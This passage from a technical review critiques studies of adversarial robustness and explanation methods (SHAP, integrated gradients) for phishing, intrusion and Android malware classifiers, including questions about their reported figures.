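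For a linear score, the partial dependence plot is a straight line with slope w_i. Altering the data can move the line up or down but can't change its slope. The plot therefore describes the weight reliably but can't show whether the feature still predicts the label under attack. A conditional dependence plot also reflects correlations between features. For the suppressor in the two-feature example, the partial dependence plot slopes steeply down, while the conditional plot is flat.

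More recent work alters the inputs the model classifies. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) trained small neural networks to detect phishing websites and network intrusions. They attacked the networks by changing each standardised feature within a budget, which they varied from 0 to 0.3. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over that range, or the area under the security curve divided by the width of the range. For robust training, they altered a fifth of each batch with a budget of 0.05.

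| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Index, single-step attack | Index, multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Standard | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Phishing | Robust | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Intrusion | Standard | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Intrusion | Robust | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The phishing results suggest that robust training helped and did little harm. The last row is hard to believe, however, because average accuracy under a well-designed attack can't exceed the clean accuracy of 0.73. Either the figures or the attacks must be faulty.

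The multi-step attack should also do at least as much damage as the single-step one. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute its poor results to repeatedly projecting inputs back into the permitted range. A simpler explanation is that it took ten steps of 0.01, so it could not move a feature by more than 0.1, even when the budget was 0.3. At that budget, the single-step attack reduced accuracy on phishing to 0.30, while the multi-step attack left it at about 0.72, so the single-step results are the better guide.

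The index also depends on the range of budgets. In the running example, the standard classifier has an index of 88.4% for budgets up to 0.1, compared with 82.9% for the strong feature alone. For budgets up to 0.3, the order reverses: the standard classifier has 76.7% and the strong feature 80.1%. The curve is therefore worth publishing along with the index.

To measure attribution drift, Rajhans and Khawarey used SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution to the prediction over the possible orders of adding features. A feature's drift is the average absolute change in its SHAP value under attack. In the phishing data, drift was highest for features describing redirects and links to outside resources. They conclude that these are largely the features to which the loss is most sensitive. But the sensitive features they name are different, such as insecure forms and the number of dashes in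 the address, and they don't report a correlation between drift and sensitivity.

In a linear classifier with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight w_i times its distance from its average. An attack that moves the feature by ε therefore changes its SHAP value by ε|w_i|, and this change is the feature's drift. The sensitivity of the loss to the feature is also proportional to |w_i|, so the features that drift most are also the ones to which the loss is most sensitive. Drift thus ranks features by weight and does not show which ones fail. At ε = 0.3, the strong feature in the standard classifier has a drift of 0.6 and each weak one has a drift of 0.12, yet only the strong feature still helps.

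### Does an even explanation mean a robust classifier?

Simulating attacks on complex models can be slow, so it would be useful to estimate robustness from a model's explanations. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues tested whether malware is harder to disguise when a detector's explanation spreads over many features. For one of their two measures of evenness, they took the measure that Demontis and colleagues applied to weights and applied it to each app's attributions.

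They trained five detectors, four of them linear, on apps from 2010 to 2012 and on a newer collection from 2014 to 2016. The attacker knew each detector and could only add features. For each app, they measured how confidently the detector still recognised it at different attack strengths, then averaged the results. The table shows the correlation between this average and the evenness of the integrated gradients, calculated with their other measure of evenness.

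| Linear detector | Older apps | Newer apps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The raw weights could not predict any of these differences, because a linear detector has the same weights for every app. Multiplying each weight by the feature's value makes the explanation specific to the app. This product equals the feature's integrated gradients attribution for the score, with a baseline of zero.

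Melis and colleagues conclude that evenness and robustness are strongly connected. That conclusion is reasonable for the older apps but too strong for the newer ones, especially with ridge regression, where the correlation under the second measure of evenness is only 0.10.

The correlations between evenness and robustness may also arise simply because both are related to the app's initial score. When an attacker can only add features, a linear detector's score drops because of features the app doesn't yet have, and the most useful additions are probably similar for most apps. Much of the difference in robustness between apps would then come from their initial scores. Apps with many suspicious features tend to have both high scores and even explanations. Comparing evenness with the initial score would show whether evenness improves predictions of robustness.

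Melis and colleagues limit their conclusion to attacks that change a few yes-or-no features. For other attacks, evenness can be a misleading sign of robustness. In the running example, equal weights, the most even possible, give only 36.2% accuracy when the attacker can move every feature by 0.3. There is little need to judge a linear detector's robustness by evenness, because its worst attack is easy to compute.
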